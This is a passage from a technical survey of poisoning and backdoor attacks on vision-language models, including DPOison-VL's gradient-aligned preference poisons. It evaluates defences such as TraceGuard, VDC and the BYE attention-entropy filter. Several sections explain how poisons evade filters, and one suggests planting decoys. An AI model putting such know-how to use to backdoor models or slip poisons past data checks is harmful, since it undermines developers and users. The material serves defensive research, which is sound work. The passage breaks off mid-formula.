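Jian and Yang's attack, DPOison-VL, was not designed to evade these filters. It targets DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and which developers use to make VLMs hallucinate less, among other things. The experiments used 12,283 clean preference pairs, some comparing two descriptions of a picture and others comparing answers about whether an object was present.

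In the car example, the attacker alters photographs of blue cars so that the model calls red cars blue. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer on red cars, meaning the direction in weight space that increases this preference fastest. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the DPO loss on the poisoned pairs. Training moves the weights against $g_p$. If $g_p$ points the same way as $g_t$, the same step also weakens the preference for "red" on red cars. The attacker therefore changes the pixels, by at most 8/255, to maximise

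$$\frac{\langle g_t, g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|_2\,\|g_p\|_2}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and it equals 1 when they align perfectly. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) developed the technique for image classifiers. Computing the gradients requires the model's pre-DPO weights, which are public for open VLMs. Jian and Yang then rank the finished candidates by how far each should shift the preference and keep the strongest.

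They compared the result with two alternatives on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small VLM. One adds random noise of the same maximum size. The other leaves the target images unchanged and swaps the better and worse answers, which a human reviewer could notice. The first three result columns show ASR, and the last shows accuracy on the unaltered kind of subject, such as blue cars, after DPOison-VL.

| Intended error | Poison rate | Random noise | Swapped answers | DPOison-VL | Accuracy |
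|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump is Biden | 2% | 2.5% | 83.8% | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Red cars are blue | 5% | 0.0% | 64.0% | 66.5% | 97.8% |
| Red traffic lights are green | 2% | 1.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 97.2% |

Correct pairs with altered images worked about as well as openly false ones. Poisons crafted on this model were weaker on three other VLMs, but still raised their ASR by 12 to 58.5 percentage points.

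### Filters that did worse than chance

Jian and Yang mixed the poisoned images for the car and traffic-light tasks with the clean training images and scored them all with two public CLIP encoders. The table shows recall when the filter removes the highest-scoring 5% or 10% of images, averaged over the two tasks.

| Score | ViT-B/32, top 5% | ViT-B/32, top 10% | ViT-L/14, top 5% | ViT-L/14, top 10% |
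|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 5.00% | 10.00% | 5.00% | 10.00% |
| k-distance | 0.00% | 0.33% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| DAO | 0.16% | 0.81% | 0.33% | 0.98% |
| SLOF | 3.50% | 8.46% | 4.88% | 12.93% |

These percentages are consistent with 615 poisons per task, a poison rate of 5%. If so, removing the top 10% with ViT-L/14 would catch about 80 poisons per task using SLOF, 6 using DAO and 2 using k-distance.

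Jian and Yang did not retrain on the filtered data, but judging by these numbers, filtering would help little. The poison rate would be about 4.8% after SLOF. After k-distance, it would rise to about 5.6%, because nearly everything k-distance removed was clean.

The most likely explanation is that the poisoned photographs for each task all showed the same subject. They came from fewer than 250 pictures of blue cars, or of green traffic lights, while the clean images showed many kinds of everyday scenes. A CLIP encoder places pictures of the same subject close together, so 615 poisoned examples would form a dense cluster in a thinly spread dataset. Their k-distances would be among the smallest, and a filter that removes the examples with the largest k-distances would almost never remove them. The poisons also used each photograph two or three times on average, but the clean data reused images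 too, with 12,283 pairs sharing 5,392 images, so the common subject probably matters more.

This also explains SLOF's near-random result. An image in the middle of a dense cluster has about the same radius as its neighbours, so its score is close to 1, like that of a typical clean image.

DAO's failure may come from its exponent. Pictures of blue cars probably vary in fewer ways than pictures of everything else. Suppose a poison has a ratio of 1.3 in a region of dimension 8, and a clean image has a ratio of 1.2 in a region of dimension 20. SLOF ranks the poison higher, but DAO gives the poison a score of about 8 (1.3^8) and the clean image about 38 (1.2^20). Jian and Yang do not report the dimensions, so this explanation is a guess.

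The CLIP experiments also used an encoder that had trained on the poisons and learned the trigger as a strong feature. The public encoders had never seen Jian and Yang's poisons. The attacker chose the pixel changes for their effect on Qwen3-VL's gradients and had no reason to move the images far in CLIP's embedding space, so the filter probably could not distinguish a poisoned image of a blue car from a clean one.

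Geiping and colleagues had found something similar with image classifiers. They poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, and an outlier filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisons. If the filter worked within the poisoned class, where 2,000 of the 5,000 images were poisons, random removal would have caught 200. The older *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a filter that uses class labels as well as neighbours. This would help little here even if preference data had class labels, because an image of a blue car with the answer "Blue" matches the other blue cars around it.

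A defender could remove the densest examples instead of the sparsest. That might catch these poisons, but it would also remove clean images of common subjects and miss the rare triggered images that Huang and colleagues found. The defender would have to know in advance which kind of poison to expect. Shadowcast poisons might escape both filters, because feature collision places each one near real photographs of somebody else.

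### JPEG and cropping on preference poisons

Jian and Yang also tried the two simple image transformations that Xu and colleagues had used against Shadowcast. They either compressed each poisoned image as a JPEG at one fixed quality or randomly cropped or resized it, then trained Qwen3-VL-2B on the result at poison rates from 1% to 8%.

After cropping or resizing, the identity poisons made the model identify Trump as Biden in about 90% of tests at a 3% poison rate. They also remained strong after JPEG compression at moderate poison rates. The traffic-light poisons reached a similar attack success rate after cropping or resizing at a 4% poison rate. JPEG compression made them less efficient, but the attacker could compensate by adding more poisoned samples.

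JPEG compression was much more effective against the car-colour poisons, whose ASR stayed limited even at high poison rates. Jian and Yang suggest that these perturbations depend more on the fine detail that compression discards. The car attack was also the weakest of the three without JPEG, so a smaller reduction was enough to make it fail. JPEG's coarser treatment of colour does not obviously explain the difference, because the traffic-light attack also involves colour.

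Accuracy on ordinary images stayed high throughout, but Jian and Yang describe transforming only the poisoned images. A real defender would not know which images were poisoned and would have to compress or crop all 12,283 clean examples as well, so the experiment does not show how this defence would affect accuracy on ordinary images.

These attackers had not simulated either transformation when they crafted the poisons. Geiping and colleagues measured how much that can matter for gradient alignment, using a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their attack succeeded 100% of the time when the developer trained without random crops and flips, and 32.5% of the time with them. When the attacker included the same kinds of changes in the search for the perturbation, the success rate rose to 91.25%.

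## TraceGuard and checks that an image agrees with its text

Outlier filters compare images with other images and ignore the accompanying text. Many poisons are easier to spot by comparing the image with its caption, as when the caption of a street photograph describes a banana. A filter that scores each image-text pair separately catches obvious mismatches like this one, but it does badly on feature-collision poisons, whose captions correctly describe their images.

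TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, looks for relationships that recur across many image-text pairs. It removed every Shadowcast poison in its main test, but almost none when its developers switched to certain other encoders.

### Scoring one pair at a time

CLIP gives an image and a matching caption nearby embeddings, so the simplest check is the cosine of the angle between the two. *CLIPScore* (2021) turned this into a quality score for captions, and *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) writes it as

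$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0),$$

where $v$ is the embedding of the image and $c$ that of the caption. The factor of 2.5 only spreads the scores over a more readable range. A filter discards the lowest-scoring pairs, so the constant does not affect which ones it removes.

This check works well when the attacker's captions clearly don't match the images. In Li and colleagues' tests on CLIP training data, it removed 97.40% of the poisons in a patch attack and all of them in an attack that gives chosen images false captions. In both cases it discarded just under 5% of the clean pairs.

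A single score for the whole pair can hide a small mismatch. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares image patches with individual words and then, like RoCLIP, re-pairs images with captions from a random pool. The method is designed for training CLIP, where a roughly correct caption is good enough, but a fine-tuning example that asks for the colour of one car needs its own answer.

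Work on retrieval databases points to the same weakness. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) found that image-text similarity scores for poisoned and clean descriptions overlapped heavily. Generated captions have a similar weakness. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vis-Poison* that such captions tend to leave out the small detail an attacker edited.

### The same photograph in two encoders

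Whether the filter catches a feature-collision poison may depend on which encoder computes the score. Suppose a clean photograph of Joe Biden has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its caption, and the filter discards pairs below 0.25. The attacker alters the photograph so that encoder A places it among photographs of Donald Trump. With encoder A, the similarity might fall to 0.23, and the filter would discard the pair even though it looks correct to a person. Encoder B might barely respond to these changes and still give 0.30, so the filter would keep the poison.

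These numbers are invented, but a real measurement supports the example of encoder B. *Nightshade* (2023) poisons text-to-image generators with pictures that look like a dog to a person and have a caption about a dog, but whose features inside the generator resemble a cat's. At a 10% false-positive rate, an image-text filter caught 89% of openly mismatched pairs and 47% of Nightshade's. Removing the pairs it caught lowered the attack's success by less than 4%. The filter's encoder was trained to match pictures with text, whereas the generator's was trained to reconstruct pictures, and the perturbation transferred poorly from the generator's encoder to the filter's.

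Li and colleagues measured image-text similarity for Shadowcast poisons too. The typical poison scored somewhat lower than the typical clean pair, but only 2% of the poisons scored below the 5th percentile of clean pairs. They computed the features with a public CLIP model, ViT-B/32, which is smaller than the encoder in LLaVA-1.5.

Nobody seems to have scored Shadowcast poisons with the attacked encoder itself (encoder A in the example). A defender could do this easily for LLaVA, because its CLIP image encoder has a matching text encoder. The mismatch might still be small, because the caption describes a man at a podium as well as naming him, and most of that description fits both men. CLIP's score also uses one summary vector for the image, whereas LLaVA passes a grid of vectors to its language model, so a poison that matches the grid may not move the summary vector as far.

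### Questioning a model about the picture

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, replace the similarity score with questions. A language model writes questions from the label alone. For "airplane", one of them asks whether the object in the image is designed for flying. A VLM, InstructBLIP, answers the questions while looking at the image. VDC also asks for a general description and has ChatGPT judge whether it fits the label. With $N_q$ questions, the score of example $i$ is the share of answers that fit:

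$$s_i = \frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{j=1}^{N_q} \mathbf{1}\{\text{answer } j \text{ fits the label}\}.$$

VDC removes the example if $s_i$ is below 0.5. It uses six questions on CIFAR-10, so an example needs at least three fitting answers to stay.

With 9% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, VDC caught an average of 99.91% of the poisoned images across six trigger attacks and removed 2.75% of the clean images. After retraining, the average ASR fell from 98.00% to 1.63%, with no loss of accuracy. VDC never trains on the suspect data, so its detection, unlike a neighbourhood filter's, does not depend on how many images are poisoned. On images of ten dog breeds, whose labels are harder to tell apart, it caught 98.68% of the poisoned images.

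Every poison in those tests had a false label. Zhu and colleagues state that their method, VDC, is unsuitable for clean-label attacks, and Li and colleagues' test on Shadowcast confirms this. VDC removed 14.00% of the poisons and 23.41% of the clean pairs, so removing the same number of pairs at random would have caught more poisons. The false-positive rate is probably high because a detailed caption contains many claims about an image, rather than the single claim in a class name, and the questioning model can get any of them wrong.

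A defender could also replace the original text with captions written by a model. *Nightshade* reports that this lowered the attack's success by less than 6%, because the new captions often still included the attacker's concept. A captioner that recognises Biden in a Shadowcast poison image would also include the attacker's concept in its caption.

### What a small poison set has to achieve

Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard around joint influence, which they argue an attacker cannot hide without weakening the attack, because a few poisoned examples among thousands of clean ones must push the model in the same direction to change its behaviour.

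Let $J$ measure how strongly a trained model shows the attacker's intended behaviour, and suppose the attack succeeds if the poisons raise $J$ by at least $\kappa$. Call anything that several poisons share, such as a trigger or a link between Trump's face and Biden's name, a pattern $z$. To a first approximation, the increase is

$$\Delta J = R + \epsilon \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} I(z),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poison rate counted against the whole set, $I(z)$ is the joint influence of the poisons with pattern $z$, and $R$ is everything the approximation misses. If $R$ alone is too small to make the attack succeed, at least one pattern must satisfy

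$$I(z) \ge \frac{\kappa - |R|}{\epsilon\,|\mathcal{Z}|} > 0.$$

The second step concerns how influences add up. For a linear layer of the network, the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ of two examples satisfy

$$\langle g_i, g_j\rangle = \langle h_i, h_j\rangle\,\langle \delta_i, \delta_j\rangle.$$

Here $h$ is the example's input to the layer, and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. Two poisons reinforce each other if the model represents them similarly and they push its output in the same direction. The poisons should therefore leave a trace in how examples relate to one another, even if every image-text pair looks normal by itself.

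The argument has two weak points. First, the bound shrinks as $\epsilon|\mathcal{Z}|$ grows, so an attacker who plants five times as many poisons and spreads them over five patterns needs only a twenty-fifth as much influence from any one pattern. Second, the mathematics concerns gradients inside the victim's model, while the filter uses embeddings from a public encoder, and Li and colleagues call the link between the two an empirical prediction.

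### Six features of the whole dataset

TraceGuard embeds every image and text with CLIP ViT-B/32 and finds each example's $k=10$ nearest neighbours by image, $\mathcal{N}_x(i)$, and by text, $\mathcal{N}_y(i)$. Here $e_x$ and $e_y$ are the image and text embeddings, scaled to length 1.

*Neighbor Support* supplies two features. The image-to-text version takes the examples whose images are most similar to that of example $i$ and measures how well their texts agree with its text. The text-to-image version does the same with images and texts swapped.

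$$S_{x\to y}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_x(i)} \langle e_y(y_i), e_y(y_j)\rangle, \qquad S_{y\to x}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_y(i)} \langle e_x(x_i), e_x(x_j)\rangle$$

*Neighbor Disagreement* compares two short walks through the data. One steps to an image neighbour and then to a text neighbour, and the other takes the steps in the opposite order. With $P_x$ and $P_y$ as the matrices of step probabilities,

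$$D(i) = \|(P_xP_y - P_yP_x)_{i,:}\|_2.$$

The value is large if the two walks end among different examples. This might happen when a photograph is close to pictures of one person but its caption is close to another person's name.

The *Image-Text Support Gap* measures how much similarity disappears when the comparison switches from one modality to the other. If $\rho_x(i)$ is the average image similarity between $i$ and its image neighbours, and $\rho_y(i)$ is the equivalent for text, then

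$$d_x = \rho_x(i) - S_{x\to y}(i), \qquad d_y = \rho_y(i) - S_{y\to x}(i), \qquad G(i) = \max(d_x, d_y).$$

The last two features use short pieces of text, called spans. $A(i)$ is the set of spans in the text of example $i$. *Text-Span Frequency* is the share of the dataset $D$ that contains the example's most common span. *Text-Span Erasure Gain* is the largest rise in image-to-text support from deleting one span $z$:

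$$F(i) = \max_{z\in A(i)} \frac{|\{u\in D : z\in A(u)\}|}{|D|}, \qquad E(i) = \max_{z\in A(i)} \big[S^{-z}_{x\to y}(i) - S_{x\to y}(i)\big]_+$$

If deleting "Joe Biden" makes a caption much more like those of similar images, the name is the odd part.

With thresholds set to flag 5% of clean pairs, Neighbor Disagreement caught 90% of the Shadowcast poisons, Erasure Gain 72%, the Support Gap 70%, and image-to-text support only 17%. The last filter flags pairs with low support, but the typical poison had higher image-to-text support than the typical clean pair, probably because a poison's nearest neighbours include other poisons, whose captions also name Biden.

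So TraceGuard may simply be detecting a cluster of captions about one man. Li and colleagues' experiments with weakened attacks are some evidence against this. They kept the number of poisons fixed and weakened the link between the two concepts, which lowered Shadowcast's ASR from 97.2% to 55.0% and then to 10.0%. The features separated weak poisons from clean data less well than they separated strong ones. A harder test would be to add ordinary photographs of Biden with correct captions and check whether TraceGuard removes them.

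### Setting the cutoff without the poison rate

TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings. One uses the two support scores together, one uses Neighbor Disagreement, and two pair Erasure Gain with Frequency or with the Support Gap. The fifth uses whichever of the six features makes an example look most suspicious. Each example then gets an agreement count, the number of rankings that place it in their top tenth:

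$$a_i = \sum_{v=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\{r_v(i) \ge 0.9\},$$

where $r_v(i)$ is its percentile in ranking $v$. TraceGuard picks the ranking whose top examples have the highest counts and decides how far down to cut. For a candidate fraction $p$, let $c(p)$ be the average count above the cut minus the average below it. Among fractions from 1% to 70% with $c(p)\ge 1$, it chooses the one that maximises

$$p\,(c(p) - 2).$$

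Suppose the average count is 4.5 in the top 5% of a ranking, 3.5 in the top 10% and 2.2 in the top 20%. The average over the whole dataset is 0.5, because each of the five rankings selects a tenth of it. The contrasts are then about 4.2, 3.3 and 2.1, and the objective is 0.11, 0.13 and 0.03, so TraceGuard would start with the top 10%.

TraceGuard then tries to improve this set. If an uncommon phrase appears in much of the set, TraceGuard forms an alternative set from every example in the dataset that contains the phrase. If no phrase qualifies, it looks for a small group of top feature values followed by a sharp drop. It removes the qualifying alternative with the highest contrast, or the original set if none qualifies.

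This refinement made a large difference on MP-Nav, an attack similar to Shadowcast that chooses its concepts and images more carefully. The initial set contained 5.0% of the poisons and 20.1% of the clean examples, while the final set contained all of the poisons and 4.4% of the clean examples.

### Results on nineteen attacks

Li and colleagues tested eight attacks on image-text training or retrieval, nine on VLM fine-tuning, and two that originally targeted image-only encoders. On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. In models trained on the remaining data, the attack metric (ASR in all but one case) was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations and at most 10% in 17. VDC removed the next largest share of poisons, 46.9% on average, along with 23.0% of the clean data.

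The table gives recall for the nine fine-tuning attacks, with the false-positive rate in brackets. Detect-CLIP is the DAO outlier filter.

| Attack | TraceGuard | VDC | CLIPScore | Detect-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast (feature collision) | 100.00% (7.39%) | 14.00% (23.41%) | 0.00% (5.18%) | 50.00% (4.97%) |
| MP-Nav (concept poisoning) | 100.00% (4.45%) | 0.00% (23.41%) | 0.00% (5.09%) | 10.00% (2.68%) |
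| BadMLLM (backdoor) | 99.45% (16.17%) | 11.56% (7.76%) | 6.48% (4.43%) | 0.55% (2.95%) |
| VL-Trojan (backdoor) | 100.00% (9.55%) | 86.21% (16.17%) | 96.55% (4.58%) | 8.62% (4.94%) |
| TrojVLM (backdoor) | 100.00% (0.00%) | 18.36% (20.06%) | 6.64% (3.52%) | 4.30% (3.91%) |
| BadSem (semantic mismatch) | 99.20% (5.31%) | 32.40% (10.65%) | 13.20% (4.67%) | 3.60% (4.40%) |
| TokenSwap (altered relations) | 92.13% (7.87%) | 18.93% (15.80%) | 6.27% (3.87%) | 5.07% (7.13%) |
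| Concept-Guided (ordinary object as trigger) | 100.00% (0.00%) | 14.82% (10.03%) | 7.85% (4.90%) | 3.75% (4.99%) |
| CBV (clean-label backdoor) | 90.00% (5.79%) | 8.00% (10.59%) | 7.60% (4.91%) | 12.80% (4.93%) |

None of these attacks poisons preference pairs, so it is unknown how TraceGuard would do on DPOison-VL.

The next table gives results after training, relative to a model trained without a defence. Each cell lists the reduction in ASR and then the change in clean performance, mostly in percentage points. RobustIT constrains the training instead of filtering the data.

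| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | Detect-CLIP | RobustIT | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 0.17 / +0.50 | 0.17 / +1.67 | −0.50 / +0.83 | 89.50 / −13.67 | 97.00 / −18.83 |
| MP-Nav | 12.67 / −0.67 | 0.83 / −1.00 | 1.50 / −1.17 | 94.33 / −36.83 | 93.67 / −14.17 |
| BadMLLM | −0.67 / 0.00 | −3.67 / +1.67 | −3.73 / −5.00 | 5.60 / −0.83 | 95.49 / +1.67 |
| VL-Trojan | 96.14 / −1.52 | 95.98 / −0.51 | 20.94 / +0.05 | 96.56 / −92.40 | 96.08 / −1.19 |
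| TrojVLM | 35.94 / +0.70 | 17.19 / −1.06 | 69.92 / +0.78 | 69.92 / +0.78 | 69.92 / +0.78 |
| BadSem | 8.40 / +0.05 | 19.60 / −0.09 | 2.80 / +0.03 | 62.80 / −0.67 | 74.00 / +0.05 |
| TokenSwap | 17.67 / −28.07 | 12.33 / −2.07 | 10.47 / −17.27 | 40.47 / −12.47 | 43.33 / −9.73 |
| Concept-Guided | −1.29 / +0.40 | −0.64 / −0.40 | −3.62 / −4.20 | 68.45 / −80.60 | 68.45 / +19.40 |
| CBV | 0.00 / −0.20 | −0.80 / +0.20 | −2.00 / 0.00 | 4.40 / +2.40 | −2.40 / −0.20 |

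Detect-CLIP removed half of the Shadowcast poisons but did not weaken the attack. RobustIT stopped most of the attacks that TraceGuard stopped, but twice it destroyed most of the model's ordinary ability.

The CBV and TrojVLM rows are poor evidence for any defence. CBV had an ASR of only 4.4% with no defence. On TrojVLM, Detect-CLIP caught 4.30% of the poisons and TraceGuard caught all of them, yet they had identical effects on ASR and clean performance. Small changes to the data may be enough to stop the model from learning that backdoor.

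TraceGuard failed most clearly against ToxicTextCLIP, the attack on CLIP's training that it did not weaken. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give images of one class captions that describe another. They choose captions whose background details also suit the target class, then generate many variations. TraceGuard caught 91.33% of these poisons. CLIPScore caught only slightly more, 93.67%, but cut the ASR by 46 points. An attack's success can therefore depend more on which poisons survive filtering than on how many do.

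### Removing the same number of other examples

Any filter shrinks the dataset, which could weaken an attack regardless of which examples are removed. To test this, Li and colleagues removed as many examples as TraceGuard did, but chose them by other methods. For BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack on CLIP, the attack success rate was 88.67% with no removal, 88.80% after random removal and 87.87% after removal based on similarity and density scores. TraceGuard reduced it to 4.20%, close to the 5.60% measured after removing every poisoned example.

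They ran similar controls on three of the VLM attacks, with one training run each. The table gives ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Examples removed | Shadowcast | MP-Nav | TokenSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.17% (90.17%) | 94.33% (88.33%) | 76.80% (55.00%) |
| TraceGuard's selection | 0.17% (72.00%) | 0.83% (74.50%) | 6.27% (93.93%) |
| As many random clean examples | 98.17% (93.00%) | 76.00% (82.33%) | 73.80% (28.20%) |
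| Only the poisons TraceGuard caught | 0.17% (69.67%) | 0.17% (69.67%) | 6.53% (93.87%) |
| All poisons | 0.17% (69.50%) | 0.17% (70.17%) | 1.13% (98.93%) |

In the Shadowcast column, accuracy fell just as much when the researchers removed only the poisons and kept every clean example, so false positives did not cause TraceGuard's 18.83-point loss in the earlier comparison. TraceGuard's model was no less accurate here than one that never saw a poison. Perhaps the poisons' detailed, truthful captions taught the undefended model something that raised its score on the accuracy test.

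TokenSwap shows how much single runs can vary. In the main comparison, TraceGuard left an ASR of 39.2% on this attack, not 6.27%.

### Attackers who rewrite the captions or the pixels

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against an attacker who had full knowledge of it and could adapt three attacks, BadCLIP++, MP-Nav and Text-Guided Backdoor (TGB). TGB targets image retrieval and uses an ordinary word as its trigger. The attacker could spread the target wording over two, four or eight alternatives, alter the images so that their image and text neighbours agreed better, or do both. Each cell shows ASR before and after filtering, averaged over three training runs, with TraceGuard's recall in brackets.

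| Adaptation | BadCLIP++ | MP-Nav | TGB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.40 → 4.20 (100%) | 94.33 → 0.67 (100%) | 26.46 → 1.55 (100%) |
| Images | 8.80 → 9.40 (99.67%) | 3.89 → 0.83 (75%) | 14.84 → 21.09 (16.89%) |
| 2 wordings | 86.47 → 4.20 (100%) | 95.39 → 0.67 (100%) | 33.88 → 16.49 (12.67%) |
| 4 wordings | 87.33 → 9.00 (100%) | 95.44 → 0.67 (100%) | 17.44 → 14.33 (23.78%) |
| 8 wordings | 87.20 → 9.00 (100%) | 95.06 → 0.67 (100%) | 11.54 → 28.80 (29.33%) |
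| Images, 2 wordings | 3.27 → 10.73 (99.67%) | 3.50 → 0.72 (80%) | 19.08 → 11.88 (12.67%) |
| Images, 4 wordings | 8.07 → 10.20 (1%) | 2.56 → 1.00 (80%) | 18.80 → 20.11 (23.78%) |
| Images, 8 wordings | 9.27 → 9.60 (1%) | 2.39 → 0.94 (75%) | 17.28 → 30.26 (29.33%) |

Rewording helped the attacker on TGB but not on BadCLIP++ or MP-Nav. On TGB, recall never exceeded 30% after any adaptation, and the ASR was sometimes higher after filtering than before. The TGB averages are noisy, though, and with eight wordings the ASR after filtering had a standard deviation of about 20 points.

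Altering the images ruined BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav even without a filter. This supports the joint-influence argument less than it seems to, because the attacker optimised for agreement between neighbours and similarity to the target text, but apparently not for the original attack's effect on the model. The attacker also ran only 40 steps, compared with 2,000 in Shadowcast's search. Pursuing both goals at once, for longer, might preserve more of the attack's strength. Li and colleagues did not adapt Shadowcast, and they say their results do not prove that evasion must weaken an attack.

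### Clean data, rare poisons and several attackers

TraceGuard always removes some data. If no cutoff stands out, it removes the top 1% of a ranking. In practice, it removed far more than 1% from data with no poisons.

Li and colleagues ran the filter on clean examples from the web dataset CC3M and from the training and validation parts of COCO, a standard photo collection. It discarded between 5% and 10% of each. When they mixed these sources in equal parts with a fourth, CIRR, it discarded 20% of the mixture, including 41.42% of the CC3M examples, 25.77% of CIRR, and 7.07% and 5.73% of the two COCO parts. It had discarded only 5.00% of CC3M when run on that dataset alone. Developers often combine sources for fine-tuning, and a filter like this could remove much of one legitimate source because its images and captions relate to each other differently from those in the rest.

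In tests at different poison rates, TraceGuard found none of the BadCLIP++ poisons at any of the four rates between 0% and 5%, yet still discarded 10% of the data. At 20%, it removed 20.07% of the data, including all the poisons, and ASR fell from 99.20% to 4.00%. However, it also caught every poison in the main BadCLIP++ test, where the removal figures imply a poison rate of only about 0.3%. Detection evidently depends on the surrounding data as well as the poison rate.

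TraceGuard also chooses a single suspicious set and does not merge it with the alternatives. It caught every poison from the patch attack when that was the only attack in the data, but only 4.67% of them when the data also contained BadCLIP++ poisons. An attacker might exploit this by planting a conspicuous group of decoys for the filter to remove instead of the real poisons, though nobody seems to have tried it.

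### How many poisons would survive

In the Shadowcast experiments, Xu and colleagues used 3,500 clean pairs and up to 200 poisons. With the largest dose, TraceGuard at its average error rates would miss $200 \times 0.016 \approx 3$ poisons and discard $3{,}500 \times 0.054 = 189$ clean pairs. About half of the discarded pairs would be poisons. The three remaining poisons should be harmless, since the label attacks needed about 30 to succeed more than 60% of the time.

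However, TraceGuard tends to find either almost all of a group of poisons or almost none of it, so the averages do not describe a typical run. The result can depend on the choice of encoder. Li and colleagues repeated the filtering with four other public encoders. The table gives recall, with the false-positive rate in brackets, and the last column averages the recall they report for the 19 attacks.

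| Encoder | Shadowcast | MP-Nav | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% (7.39%) | 100% (4.45%) | 98.4% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2% (5.09%) | 0% (5.03%) | 67.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% (11.28%) | 0% (11.28%) | 72.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% (49.90%) | 100% (53.30%) | 63.3% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% (7.39%) | 0% (9.65%) | 28.1% |

With ResNet-50, 196 of the 200 poisons would survive, and the attack would probably be as strong as with no filter. With OpenCLIP, the filter would remove all 200 poisons but also about 1,750 of the 3,500 clean pairs. The default encoder performs much better than the others, which suggests that the method's fixed settings suit it unusually well, so 98.4% is probably optimistic for new attacks. A defender who does not know which examples are poisoned also cannot directly tell which encoder detects them.

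## Believe Your Eyes, a filter based on attention entropy

Rong and colleagues presented the Believe Your Eyes (BYE) filter at NeurIPS in 2025. The defender fine-tunes the VLM on the suspect data, measures how the tuned model distributes its attention over each training image, and discards the examples where nearly all the attention falls on a few small areas. BYE uses no outside encoder, unlike TraceGuard, whose results depended heavily on which encoder computed its embeddings.

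BYE almost eliminated a black-square backdoor from LLaVA-1.5. InternVL2.5, a newer model, still gave the attacker's answer on 7% to 12% of triggered test inputs, even though BYE caught a larger share of the poisoned samples in that model's fine-tuning data.

### Attention collapse

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. LLaVA-1.5 divides the image into a 24×24 grid and passes one vector per cell to the language model, which makes 576 image tokens. Before the model produces a new token, each layer gives every earlier token $j$ a weight:

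$$a_j = \frac{\exp(u\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(u\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $u$ is a vector computed at the current position, $k_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$, and $d$ is their dimension. The weights add up to 1, and the layer mixes information from the earlier tokens in those proportions.

BYE uses the attention weights that the model assigns to the image tokens when it produces the first token of its answer. These weights are usually spread over much of the image in a clean example, but when the image contains a patch trigger, most of the weight is on the few tokens that contain the patch. Rong and colleagues call this attention collapse. Training plausibly causes it because the patch alone determines the answer to a poisoned example.

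Zhang and colleagues observed the same concentration of attention in LLaVA-1.5 after training only its connector. The image tokens with unusually high attention weights coincided with the patch, and the image as a whole received more attention while the question received less. Suppressing those tokens disabled the backdoor, and the model still responded to the rest of the image. The concentration therefore seems to be part of how a patch backdoor works rather than a side effect.

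### Entropy as a measure of spread

Entropy turns the spread of the weights into one number. Let $p_j$ be the weight on image token $j$ divided by the total weight on all image tokens. Then

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j.$$

If the attention is spread evenly over all 576 tokens, $H = \ln 576 = 6.36$ nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If it is spread evenly over four, $H = \ln 4 = 1.39$ nats. Four is realistic for this trigger because, in a square photograph, the black square is one and a half grid cells wide and sits at the centre of the image, where four cells meet.

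A partial collapse lowers the entropy much less. The entropy is 2.21 nats if those four tokens receive 90% of the weight and the other 572 share the rest evenly, and 4.56 nats if the four receive half the weight.

Dividing by the total weight on the image matters because the raw weights also reflect how much attention the image receives compared with the text. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *EntropyScan*, a related method that checks whole models. Suppose a clean image receives 10% of all attention, evenly spread, while a poisoned image receives 50%, all on four tokens. With raw weights, the entropies would be 0.87 and 1.04, so attention would look more spread out on the poisoned image than on the clean one. With normalised weights, the entropies are 6.36 and 1.39.

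### From a trial run to a cleaned dataset

BYE works through the following steps:

1. Fine-tune the VLM on the whole suspect dataset, including any poisons.
2. Run the tuned model on every training example and record the attention entropy at each layer.
3. For each layer, fit two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves to the entropies of all the examples.
4. Keep only the layers where the two curves are far apart.
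5. Average each example's entropy over those layers.
6. Fit two Gaussian curves to the averages and discard the examples that belong to the lower one.
7. Fine-tune again on the remaining examples.

Fitting two curves in this way is called Gaussian mixture clustering. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at the curves, estimates how likely each example is to belong to each curve, and adjusts the curves' centres, widths and sizes to match. It repeats the last two steps until the curves settle. It needs no examples already labelled as clean or poisoned.

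Many layers show no useful difference between clean and poisoned examples, and including them adds noise. BYE therefore calculates a separation index for each layer $l$:

$$\text{BSI}_l = \frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the centres of the two curves and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard deviations. BYE keeps a layer if the index is at least 2.0. Suppose one layer has curves centred at 2.6 and 5.4 nats, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4. Its index is 2.8, so BYE keeps it. Another layer has curves centred at 5.0 and 5.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its index is about 0.7, so BYE ignores it.

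With $S$ as the set of layers that BYE keeps, the score of an example with image $x$ and question $q$ is

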